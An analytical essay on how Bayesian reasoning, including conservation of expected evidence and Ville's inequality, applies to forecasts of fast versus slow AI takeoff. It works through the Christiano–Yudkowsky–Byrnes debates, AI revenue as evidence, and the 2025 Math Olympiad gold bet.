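In the main example, the person's credence will probably rise in the first period. After ten periods it will more likely than not be below 20%, because there is a 55% chance of two or more stalls. The person is 80% sure that takeoff will be slow, and enough evidence would eventually show it, so they are also 80% sure that their credence will end up near zero if they keep watching indefinitely. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely should therefore expect, in the long run, to find it even less likely. Carlsmith suggests that sceptics about AI risk ask themselves whether they really expect this. If they secretly expect to grow more worried, and aren't in a case like the river, their credence is probably too low.

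This is consistent with the theorem, though it can look like a breach. If evidence tends to pull people towards the truth, the credence of someone who is right will tend to rise. But they shouldn't expect it to rise on average, because they don't know they are right.

In *Posterior Probabilities*, Hart and Rinott (2020) assign the two points of view to different people. Alice doesn't know whether a claim is true, and she expects no change in her credence on average. Carroll knows it is true, and he expects Alice's credence to rise. In the takeoff example, an onlooker who somehow knew takeoff would be fast would expect the person's credence to average 20.9% after one period and about 29% after ten. An onlooker who knew it would be slow would expect an average of 19.8% after one period and about 18% after ten. The person weights the first onlooker's forecast at 20% and the second's at 80%,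 and the weighted average is exactly 20%.

Hart and Rinott's one-line proof uses Bayes' rule. The chance of reaching a given posterior if the claim is true, divided by the overall chance of reaching it, equals that posterior divided by the prior. For example, ten straight advances raise the person's credence from 20% to 44.8%, a factor of 2.24. The probability of ten straight advances is 35% if takeoff will be fast and about 16% overall, which is the same ratio. Credences above the prior are therefore more likely if the claim is true, and credences below it are less likely.

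The expected movement towards the truth can be very small over short periods. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) consider a woman who thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded, in which case it will show a five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If the die is loaded, a single throw has an 80% chance of showing another number and lowering her credence to 9.6%, and a 20% chance of showing a five and raising it to 11.8%. Her average credence after the throw is 10.06%, which is slightly closer to the truth, even though the throw will most probably move her away from it. Francetich and Kreps trace the result to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing.

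The drift can also reverse if the claim is true in an unusual way. One of Hart and Rinott's examples has three equally likely cases, which could stand for a slow takeoff, a fast one that follows visible advances, and a fast one that begins quietly. Credence in either kind of fast takeoff starts at 66.7%. Suppose an advance has a probability of 3/8 in the first case, 3/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. Seeing it raises the credence to 76.9%, and not seeing it lowers the credence to 54.5%. If the quiet kind is coming, the two results are equally likely, so the credence will average 65.7%, slightly lower than it started even though a fast takeoff is on its way. People who expect a fast takeoff to begin quietly can fairly appeal to this, provided they lower their credence when the advances fail to appear.

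### How far a credence can rise

A person can predict that their credence will rise, but they can't be confident that it will rise a lot. The chance that a credence will ever grow k-fold is at most 1/k, so it has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold.

To see why, let p be the present credence and q the probability that it ever reaches k × p. Suppose the person decides to stop following the news as soon as it does, or on some distant final date if it never does. Each piece of news leaves the expected credence where it was, so choosing when to stop can't change the average, and the expected credence on stopping is still p. The cases in which the credence got to k × p contribute at least q × k × p to that average. The other cases can't contribute less than zero. So

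p ≥ q × k × p

and dividing both sides by k × p gives q ≤ 1/k. The final date can be as far off as one likes, so the limit covers the whole future.

The result is an instance of Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) presents it as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average. Ville's limit is often close to the actual probability. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes it as "quite tight" in practice, with a small gap because credences move in jumps and overshoot the target. In the main example, if the credence ever passes 40%, it will first do so at a value below 43%. Otherwise, it will eventually sink to zero. The chance that it ever doubles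 is therefore between 47% and 50%.

A sceptic with a 1% credence in a fast takeoff has to think there is at most a 50% chance that their credence will ever reach 2%, at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%, and at most a 2% chance that it will ever reach 50%. Suppose they say that they would move to 50% if AI systems were doing most AI research and progress had sharply accelerated, and that there is a 20% chance of seeing this before any takeoff. Those two statements commit them to a credence of at least 10% now.

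The same limit applies to someone who is 99% confident in a fast takeoff, because their credence in a slow takeoff is 1%. They have to think there is at most a 10% chance that their credence in a fast takeoff will ever drop to 90%, and at most a 2% chance that it will ever drop to 50%. If they give a 10% chance to seeing AI systems do most AI research with no acceleration, and seeing this would drop them to 50%, they can't be above 95% now. Carlsmith also applies the limit to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% has to be at least 99% sure that they will never fall to 99%.

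A tighter version holds for a single observation. The credence after seeing E can't be higher than the prior divided by the probability of E, because P(H and E) can't be higher than P(H). A sceptic at 1% who thought an advance 90% likely can rise only to about 1.1% when it comes, however impressive it is. Their credence could rise further only if they had thought the advance less likely. Carlsmith works through an extreme case using the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of the probability of doom, one in five million. If someone with that credence used GPT-6 and came away at 1%, their credence would have risen by a factor of 50,000. If the model's abilities changed their mind, they should have given no more than a one in 50,000 chance that it would be so capable. A sceptic who had thought GPT-6 more likely than not to be that good could at most have doubled their credence.

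Carlsmith's own estimates fail the test. In a 2021 report he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and gave a 65% chance that the kind of advanced, agentic AI that would pose the risk would be developed by then. Together the two figures implied that, if such AI were built, he would expect to put the probability of doom at about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be much more worried than that when facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. If he had expected to put it at 20%, for instance, his original estimate should have been at least 0.65 × 20%, or 13%. Soon after the report came out, he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

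A person can reason perfectly and still give their estimate nearly a 50% chance of doubling, so a doubling alone doesn't prove an error. Carlsmith allows that he may have received enough new evidence to justify the change, but he thinks it more likely that he had simply been wrong. The mismatch between the 8% and the worry he expected to feel is a stronger sign of error, and he could have found it in 2021 without waiting for any new model.

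Repeated surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse than a single one. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster at METR, which measures AI capabilities, writes that software engineering predictions made on 14 January 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later. Those predictions were about capabilities, not takeoff, and anyone can be wrong once. But if someone's credence doubles four times, it has grown sixteenfold, and at the start they should have given that increase at most a 1 in 16 chance.

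The limit applies to what a person expects before the evidence arrives. It gives them no reason to stay close to an old number once they think it was a bad one. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who started at one in five million, now finds 20% reasonable, and is tempted to settle for something lower because their earlier self would have thought such a move almost impossible. He advises the sceptic to say "oops" and adopt the number that now seems right. The sceptic probably never worked out what would change the earlier figure.

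## Stating fast and slow takeoff so that they predict different things

The definitions of fast and slow takeoff concern what happens after AI reaches human level. Before then, people can observe what AI systems can do, how much they earn and how much companies invest in them. The definitions don't supply likelihood ratios for these observations, so the first practical step is to write each hypothesis in a form that assigns probabilities to them.

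### Precursors and jumps

Fast and slow takeoff are easy to state in ways that predict the same things. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky comments line by line on Christiano's 2018 essay about takeoff speeds. Christiano had written that before incredibly powerful AI there would be AI that was "merely very powerful". Yudkowsky replied that claims like this often come true, but not in the way the people making them pictured. His example was the first nuclear pile, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical. He guaranteed that after any fast takeoff someone could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. The prediction that there will be precursors therefore has a probability close to 1 under either kind of takeoff, so its likelihood ratio is also close to 1, and finding a precursor shouldn't change anyone's mind.

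The prediction "there will be sudden jumps" also fails to distinguish fast takeoff from slow. Yudkowsky remarked that someone could look at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, and marvel at how many abilities seemed to appear at once. Someone expecting a slow takeoff could place the same step on a smooth curve.

Christiano's broader view is that big jumps happen where few people work on a problem, and that progress is smooth where many do. One critic objected that this depends on where you draw the boundary of a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but more were working on flight if you include balloons and airships. If a small team set off a fast takeoff with a new technique, a gradualist could say afterwards that many people had worked on AI but few on that technique. Christiano replied with a more definite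 prediction. In areas that matter a lot, he expects a new technology to start out worse than the old one and to attract heavy investment well before it overtakes it, so that outsiders can see it catching up. A technology that overtook everything else without this earlier stage would count against his view.

Both men also made forecasts about the economy. Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own measure (*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate, gives the figure as about a third) and 10–20% to the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagines. Yudkowsky was confident that world output would not double over four years before it doubled in one. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would stop weaker systems from having much effect on world output.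 Christiano expected people to see human-level AI coming and invest heavily, while Yudkowsky expected a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale.

### Revenue as an early test

Growth in world output would settle part of this, but late. In 2023 Christiano looked for evidence that would arrive sooner, and chose the revenue of general AI systems. He argued that these systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive if takeoff is slow, and less if it is fast. He didn't know how much less, so he supposed anywhere from $10 million, which would fit a project of ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, with each tenfold range equally likely.

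That range contains six steps. Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up. A fast takeoff therefore had a one in three chance of happening before revenue got that far, and it hadn't happened. A slow takeoff had implied all along that revenue would reach $1 billion. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5, in favour of a slow takeoff. Someone who began with a 20% credence in a fast takeoff would update like this:

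| Yearly AI revenue reached with no takeoff | Likelihood ratio, slow to fast | Credence in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| $100 billion | 3 | 7.7% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 4.0% |

Christiano anticipated the objection that on this scheme nothing could ever support a fast takeoff, and he accepted that this was so. If Bob thinks the world could end at any moment this year and Alice thinks it will end on its last day, Bob's view becomes less likely with every day that passes.

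The scheme still satisfies conservation of expected evidence. At the start, the person gives a 6.7% probability to a takeoff before revenue reaches $1 billion, which would raise their credence in a fast takeoff to 100%. They give 93.3% to revenue reaching $1 billion without a takeoff, which would lower it to 14.3%. The probability-weighted average is 20%, the same as their starting credence. The only observation here that would count as evidence for a fast takeoff is the takeoff itself.

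### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks a fast takeoff is probable, rejected the whole procedure. He does not regard large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, as early versions of human-level AI, so he thinks a belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about how much revenue these models will generate.

He compared it with the law of conservation of energy, which implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be silly to treat the law as a forecast that the half-life could be anything from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to score the law poorly once someone measured the half-life. A physicist who believes the law still needs other knowledge to predict the half-life. Byrnes would likewise forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do and how large the markets are.

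Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed is partly a claim about earlier AI. If systems short of human level transform the world first, that is a slow takeoff, so anyone who expects a fast one must believe this won't happen. They might consider only the growth in AI revenue from $1 trillion to $10 trillion unlikely, in which case revenue below $1 trillion wouldn't count against a fast takeoff. But then they need a reason for putting the limit there.

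Byrnes suggested that language models might become as important as the internet or the car and then level off. Christiano asked for a probability distribution over where they would level off. Byrnes replied that nobody sensible would have expected them to stop below $1 billion. Translation alone is said to be a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. If everyone expected AI to pass $1 billion, then passing it is little evidence for the controversial claim that AI will pass $100 trillion.

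Part of the disagreement is about what "fast takeoff" means. Christiano classifies takeoffs by what happens to the economy beforehand. Byrnes meant that less than two years would pass between the time when people widely understand how human-level AI could work and the singularity. By Byrnes's definition, several trillion dollars of revenue could come before a fast takeoff. Christiano's claim that a fast takeoff rules out an earlier economic transformation is true by his own definition, but by Byrnes's, a fast takeoff can only make such a transformation more or less likely.

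### Giving a probability to a hypothesis that implies nothing

Byrnes is right that a hypothesis with no implications for revenue doesn't spread its probability evenly over every possible revenue. But a person who holds the hypothesis still has a probability for each possible revenue if the hypothesis is true, based on their other beliefs.

Suppose that before the AI boom someone gives 20% to a fast takeoff and 80% to a slow one. They think a slow takeoff would make heavy investment before human-level AI 90% likely. A fast takeoff seems to them to imply nothing about investment, so they consider how often investors pour money into unproven technologies and arrive at 50%. The investment then comes. The odds on a fast takeoff go from 1 to 4 to

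(1 × 0.5) : (4 × 0.9) = 0.5 : 3.6

which is a credence of about 12%. Had the investment not come, the credence would have risen to 56%. The first outcome has a probability of 82% and the second 18%, and the average is 20%.

These figures are invented, but they show that impressive progress can count against a fast takeoff. If advances bring in revenue and investment over several years, and that was more likely under a slow takeoff than a fast one, people should become less confident of a fast takeoff. They may also become more confident that human-level AI is near.

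Conservation of energy avoids this problem because its rivals don't predict tritium's half-life either. If a rival law implied a half-life of about twelve years, and conservation of energy implied no particular value, the measured value of 12.3 years would favour the rival.

Most of the real dispute is over the 50%. Someone who thought investment 85% likely even with a fast takeoff coming would drop only from 20% to 19%, and Byrnes's argument about the first $1 billion amounts to choosing a high figure of this kind. There is a way to check the choice, because the person's overall forecast has to equal the weighted average of the two:

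P(investment) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × P(investment | fast)

A person who was 90% sure of the investment boom beforehand had already given it a 90% probability under a fast takeoff, so they have no reason to update. A person who was only 75% sure had given it 15% under a fast takeoff, and should now lower their credence in a fast takeoff to 4%. So a believer in fast takeoff who found the boom surprising, and who agrees that a slow takeoff made it likely, can't claim that their hypothesis had no bearing on it, because their surprise came from the low probability they gave the boom under a fast takeoff.

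A person can also split the hypothesis into versions, to show changes that the total credence hides. The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, has AI revenue soaring before a very quick takeoff, and actual revenue later exceeded its forecasts. Suppose half of the 20% belongs to a version with a boom first, which makes heavy investment 90% likely, and half to a quiet version, which makes it 50% likely. Seeing heavy investment then lowers the total credence in a fast takeoff only to about 16%. The quiet version falls from 10% to 6%, while the boom version rises slightly.

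### Numbers that belong to another hypothesis

In the same exchange Christiano gave figures for whether large deep-learning systems would transform the world, which is a separate question from how fast takeoff would be. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, was automating real cognitive work, and revenue and investment were growing very fast. He thought these observations almost certain if such systems were going to transform the world, and no more than about 25% likely otherwise. That is a likelihood ratio of at least 4, or two bits of evidence. His own credence had doubled from 25% to 50%, which implies a ratio of 3. A ratio of 4 would have raised it to 57%.

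The hypothesis behind these figures is that scaling up deep learning leads to transformation soon. It is about the method and the date, so evidence for it bears on takeoff speed only through timelines.

Another participant nevertheless applied the two bits to takeoff speed and asked why they should trouble Yudkowsky, who could accept the whole update and still consider a fast takeoff the most likely outcome. Christiano answered that a factor of two is about as much evidence as people usually get when choosing between realistic views of a messy subject. He added that ten such factors lower a credence from 99.9% to 50%, so people shouldn't ignore a couple every few years. His arithmetic is right, but each factor has to come from evidence about takeoff.

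The same participant described how someone could watch revenue grow without changing their mind. As the participant understood Yudkowsky's view, there are two kinds of cognitive work, and the weaker kind does not develop into general intelligence however much money it makes. The division would be called into question only if a system of the weaker kind did work that should require the stronger kind. Christiano wanted a description of the tasks that systems of the weaker kind can't do.

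Byrnes came close to stating fast takeoff in a way that makes distinct predictions. He doubted that language models could invent new concepts, or find and fix inconsistencies in their own beliefs, well enough to keep doing so indefinitely. He expected them to level off while still mainly assisting skilled people rather than replacing them. He expected some future kind of system to acquire the missing abilities and take off within a couple of years. He added that he could be wrong.

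This is much more useful than saying revenue is irrelevant, because events can count for or against it. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the expected levelling-off badly. They also weaken his argument for a fast takeoff, to the extent that it relied on the missing abilities arriving suddenly in a new kind of system. Someone who thinks those abilities are still missing can reply that proving theorems doesn't require them, but should name a task that does.

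### What people have said since

In 2025, Byrnes still defended the fast-takeoff view and complained that most safety researchers considered his scenario between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied that it wasn't falsified but there was evidence against it, because the slower view had predicted the massive investment that followed, while the faster view had made almost no prediction. He put the update at about 2 to 1, close to the ratio of 1.8 in the invented example.

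An update of that size moves someone at 20% down to 11%, but someone at 95% only to about 90%. Greenblatt also pointed out that such an update matters little to anyone who was very confident. He gave about 3% to an extreme version in which a small team with very little hardware goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He expected a takeoff of six months to a few years, which straddles the one-year line between fast and slow.

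Others think the evidence so far hardly bears on the question. One participant in a later discussion found the smoothness of progress mildly surprising, but said that people had only expected a sudden change once AI could do AI research and improve itself. If smooth progress was more likely under a slow takeoff, seeing it should have made a fast takeoff seem slightly less likely. The same person was willing to bet at 2 to 1 that Christiano's four-year doubling would not come first. An opponent replied that AI was already doing some AI research, and found it hard to imagine progress suddenly exploding at some threshold between automating 99.99% of someone's work and automating all of it.

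In 2026, eight years after Christiano's essay, another commentator pointed out that world output had not doubled in a four-year or a one-year period, and that AI had not discernibly affected it. By Christiano's measure, takeoff had not begun, so there had been little chance to see how fast it would be. Someone objected that takeoff had begun, because AI was already better than most people in some areas and was speeding up programming and mathematics. The commentator replied that if so, it had begun in a world AI had not yet transformed, which Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

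The dispute about revenue continued. One 2026 estimate was that AI companies earned about 0.4% of US GDP, or roughly $120 billion a year, and that their revenue was tripling each year. One observer thought this was surprisingly little for such capable and widely available models, and counted it as a point in Yudkowsky's favor. The person who made the estimate thought Yudkowsky's view implied much less revenue, and that the figure was closer to Christiano's view on a logarithmic scale. But they also thought Christiano had expected revenue to exceed $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world, which now seemed unlikely, although more than $1 trillion still seemed likely.

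These two readings use different parts of the same observation. Under Christiano's 2023 scheme, $120 billion in revenue without a takeoff favours a slow one by a factor of about 3, but the scheme leaves out how capable the models had become by then. Suppose a slow takeoff made it 90% likely that revenue would pass $100 billion, but only 30% likely that it would still be this low once models were this capable, and that the figures for a fast takeoff are 50% and 70%. Multiplying each pair gives 0.27 for slow and 0.35 for fast, so the full observation slightly favours a fast takeoff and raises a 20% credence in it to about 24%. Other figures could reverse this. An update should use the whole observation, because a person who uses only half can choose the half that supports the view they already hold.

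A contributor to the discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI* argued that small economic effects count against a slow takeoff with economic consequences, and so should move people towards a slow takeoff without such consequences and not towards a sudden one. Small effects do count against the first hypothesis, but they can support both of the others. Suppose someone gives 70% to a slow takeoff with large economic effects, 10% to a slow one without them and 20% to a fast one, and thinks the chance of seeing small effects so far is 30%, 70% and 70% under these hypotheses, respectively. Seeing small effects lowers the first probability to 50% and raises the other two to 17% and 33%. Those two grow by the same factor, but the fast takeoff gains more percentage points because it started higher.

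Large revenues don't separate a slow takeoff from no takeoff at all. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* includes the objection that software companies and Tesla also had years of very rapid growth, and nobody concluded that they would take over the world economy. Extrapolating a trend requires some explanation of what is causing it and whether the cause will last. Someone who considers only fast and slow takeoff will therefore count large revenues as evidence for slow takeoff alone, when they also support the possibility that AI becomes a large but ordinary industry.

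### The charge that a fast takeoff is unfalsifiable

In 2025, writers at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, claimed that stories of sudden AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable. Christiano had made a milder complaint in 2023. As far as he could tell, the fast takeoff view in practice allowed "anything goes" until right at the end, and its proponents were not acknowledging evidence against it.

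The charge is too strong for some versions of the fast-takeoff view. Yudkowsky forecasts that world output will not double over four years before the end, and we could observe that forecast failing. Christiano's scheme also shows that a hypothesis can become steadily less probable even when only the final event could confirm it. Bob might be right that the world could end at any moment, but he should be much less confident after eleven uneventful months.

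The charge does fit anyone who responds to every new observation by saying it is consistent with a fast takeoff. Consistency means only that the observation had a probability above zero under that hypothesis. The observation can still be strong evidence against the hypothesis if it was ten times as likely under a rival one. A gradualist who can find a precursor for anything is open to the same criticism.

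Christiano said that when people won't state what their view predicts, he will update on his own understanding of its predictions. Byrnes objected that the even spread from $10 million to $10 trillion was never his forecast. He was entitled to replace it, but if a replacement is chosen after the revenue is known, it is hard to tell whether it is just an excuse.

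## Setting the size of the update before the news: the Math Olympiad bet

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were still arguing about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a champion Go player five years earlier. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano estimated that the program's strongest successor was about six years ahead of the trend, then raised his estimate to about ten. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked, in hindsight, a measure of playing strength that made the result seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014. They couldn't settle how much AlphaGo should have changed anyone's mind, because they had no figure from before the match to hold each other to.

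To avoid this kind of argument, a person can write down the probability of each possible outcome before the event, and the credence they would have after each, then check that the probability-weighted average of those credences equals their present one. One participant in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, who had made that bet at even odds in 2023, wanted sceptics to commit early because people who haven't thought about a question can end up believing anything about it afterwards without feeling surprised.

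### Two forecasts and a promised update

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

In February 2022 Christiano published *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which set out a bet for credit as forecasters rather than money. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold standard at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, if it was built before the contest and kept to the time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He thought gold was more likely because four correct solutions are sometimes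 enough for it, and one of the four years' problem sets might suit AI.

Christiano also wrote that a gold might raise his credence in a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his credence in transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to 40%. By a hard takeoff he presumably meant one that was fast by his own economic measure, and he had elsewhere put the probability of that at about 30%.

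He didn't say what he would think if no gold came, but it follows from the theorem. For a hard takeoff,

0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × x = 30%

so x is 28.3%. The same calculation for transformative AI by 2040 gives 23.7%. He thought a failure so likely that both falls are small and easy to forget.

His figures also imply how likely he thought a gold was under each hypothesis. Moving from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff takes a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. Since he put gold at 8% overall, he must have thought it about 13% likely given a hard takeoff and 6% likely otherwise. For transformative AI by 2040, the ratio is exactly 2, from probabilities of 12.8% and 6.4%.

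Christiano added that a silver or bronze medal, to which he gave perhaps 20%, would not lead him to make any of these updates. If a lesser medal left his credence in a hard takeoff at exactly 30%, then no medal at all had to lower it slightly further than 28.3%:

| Best result by 2025 | Probability beforehand | Credence in a hard takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 50% |
| Silver or bronze | 20% | 30% |
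| No medal | 72% | 27.8% |

In the 2023 discussion of the $500 bet, a commenter who appears to be Christiano described what failure would mean for timelines. If models couldn't reason well enough to solve Olympiad problems, people should expect a larger gap between machine and human thinking, which would take bigger models to close.

Christiano also listed what a gold would not show. The bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, so a gold wouldn't favour either man's view of intelligence. The field had almost no trend, so a gold wouldn't test whether extrapolating trends works. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a jump there was compatible with smooth progress in crowded fields. Because theorem proving had little economic importance, a gold would be weak evidence about whether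 heavy investment comes before a takeoff.

The last two items are central to Christiano's case for a slow takeoff. A gold medal wouldn't affect them, so a rise of 20 points seems high.

### Scoring two forecasters

A bet can also show which forecaster to trust more. Forecasters are compared in the same way as hypotheses, using the probability each person gave the event. Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold would favor Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit. They gave no gold 84% and 92%, so a failure would favor Christiano by a ratio of about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit.

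Christiano pointed out that the same numbers come from a betting scheme. Each man starts with 1,000 points and divides them between the two outcomes in proportion to his credences. Yudkowsky puts 160 on gold and 840 on no gold, while Christiano puts 80 and 920. They then split the combined 2,000 points in proportion to their stakes on the outcome that occurred. Yudkowsky ends up with about 1,333 points and Christiano with 667 if there is a gold, or about 955 and 1,045 if there isn't.

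An onlooker who trusts the two men equally should put the chance of gold at 12%, halfway between their forecasts. Yudkowsky's share of the onlooker's trust would rise to 66.7% after a gold and fall to 47.7% without one, and the average is

0.12 × 66.7% + 0.88 × 47.7% = 50%

The onlooker therefore can't expect the bet to favour either man. But each man expects it to favour him slightly, because he uses his own forecast for the chance of gold. By Yudkowsky's forecast, he would gain about a twentieth of a bit of evidence on average, so he would need about twenty such bets to expect a gain of one bit. Christiano said that such updates are slow and that a bigger set of bets would be better.

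He also encouraged Yudkowsky to name a higher probability if he wanted more credit for a gold. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from a gold, but he would have lost 0.44 bits from a failure instead of 0.13. A forecaster who stays vague beforehand and then claims to have expected the event is asking for the larger gain without having risked the larger loss.

One commenter objected that even a factor of 2 was far too much, since neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would have multiplied the odds on Yudkowsky by 1.05 after a gold and the odds on Christiano by 1.005 after a failure. These numbers also satisfy conservation of expected evidence, provided the commenter put the chance of gold at about 9%. On these numbers, a gold was only 5% more likely if Yudkowsky's general outlook was right than if Christiano's was.

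Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, when the real question was whose model of AI was right. He added that other evidence about the two of them might overlap with this result. He moved the advice to double Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

A third forecast in the same discussion supports the objection. Another commenter gave gold a 30% chance and, when asked why, said it was just an intuition. By the same scoring, this person beat Christiano by 1.9 bits and Yudkowsky by 0.9. Few people would therefore trust this commenter nearly four times as much as Christiano about takeoff.

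The size of the credit affects what an onlooker should believe about takeoff. Suppose an onlooker trusts the two men equally and thinks Yudkowsky gives a hard takeoff 90% (an invented figure) whatever happens at the Olympiad. The onlooker starts at 60%, the average of Christiano's 30% and Yudkowsky's 90%. After a gold, Christiano moves to 50% and Yudkowsky's share of the trust rises to two thirds, which brings the onlooker to 77%. With the objector's factor of 1.05, the onlooker reaches only about 70%, and nearly all of the increase comes from Christiano's own change of mind.

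### How the bet came out

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI's Alexander Wei wrote that the model had kept to the contest's time limits and used no tools or internet access. Three former medallists had graded its proofs and agreed on 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart announced that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had officially reached the gold standard, also with 35 points. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Mowshowitz quotes the president of the Olympiad confirming Deep Think's score.

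Christiano had set out his terms before the contest, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The AI had to solve enough problems to earn a gold without partial credit. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or run a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. After the results, the market settled as "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. Yudkowsky had written on Manifold beforehand that he expected the two of them to work out from their own viewpoints how the bet settled, and hoped they would write it up.

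It is less clear how much credit Yudkowsky earned, because the two forecasts were for slightly different events. In 2021 he gave a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before one of the contests. Christiano wrote in his Manifold comment that he would have given about 10% if an AI had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems. Using 10% instead of 8% reduces Yudkowsky's credit from 1 bit to 0.68 bits.

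Neither company's model solved problem 6, the hardest. Mowshowitz thought this kept the result from being clear-cut, because Christiano's doubts had largely been about the hardest problem. Christiano's 4% forecast for that problem could not earn him credit over Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had not given a figure for it.

The missing solution also affects the update on takeoff. Christiano had written in 2022 that his update would be "somewhat more limited" if gold came in only some of the years and without the hardest problems. That happened, and it was the one kind of gold for which he had given no number. If the 50% was for a complete win, his credence should now be somewhere between 30% and 50%, but we can't tell where from what he wrote. If he had said that a limited win would move him to 40%, and had given such a win half of his 8% probability of gold, his credence after no gold would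 have been 28.7% instead of 28.3%.

The size of the update also depends on the date of the gold. The objector who proposed the factor of 1.05 would have updated more on a gold in 2022 than on one in 2025. The 2023 commenter who appears to be Christiano said that a gold that year would have led them to expect transformative AI well before 2030. If an early gold warranted a larger update than a late one, and 50% was the average over all four years, a gold in the last year should have led to a credence below 50%. We know from Christiano's confirmation who won the bet, but not his new credence in a hard takeoff.

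### How much of the update was left by July 2025

The promised move from 30% to 50% ran from 2022 to the result, and much of it should have happened on the way. Shortly before the contest, the Manifold market put gold at about 45%. Someone who agreed with the market, and otherwise kept Christiano's 2022 figures, should already have had a credence in a hard takeoff of

0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 28.3% = 38%

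The gold then raised the credence by another 12 points, not 20. According to a commenter on OpenAI's announcement, the market had earlier been as high as 85%, which corresponds to a credence of 47%. Such a person would have gone from 30% up to 47%, down to 38% as the months passed, and then up to 50%. This assumes that the news along the way mattered only because it changed the chance of gold. Christiano wrote before the contest that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

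In the discussion of OpenAI's result, one participant wrote that the headline was obviously going to happen and was "not an update for anyone paying attention". Another objected that the market had stood at around 40%. Both could be right about their own updates, because someone who was already 95% sure of a gold would learn almost nothing from it. But if that person had shared Christiano's view in 2022, they should have made most of the 20-point move before July.

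Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a stronger case that the result itself was weak evidence. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems the models solved were rated 25 or less, and problem 6 was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems at 25 or below. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and a specialised Google system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The models therefore had little chance to show a new ability, but they did show that they had become more reliable, since they solved five problems with one submission each and no logical gaps.

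Christiano had allowed for this kind of luck in 2022, saying that most of his 8% came from the chance of an easy year. But an easy year is equally likely whether takeoff will be fast or slow. The more the result depended on the choice of problems, the closer its likelihood ratio should be to 1, and the harder it is to justify his ratio of 2.3.

### General models and special provers

Christiano's reason for updating towards a hard takeoff was that a gold would suggest the limits on takeoff are "sociological facts and engineering effort" rather than the slow, smooth improvement from scaling up machine learning. If a determined team could suddenly do well in a neglected field, large gains might be possible in other neglected fields too. This reason applies best to a gold won by a purpose-built system, and he said in his Manifold comment that his main concern had been a more traditional automated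 theorem prover getting lucky with the problems.

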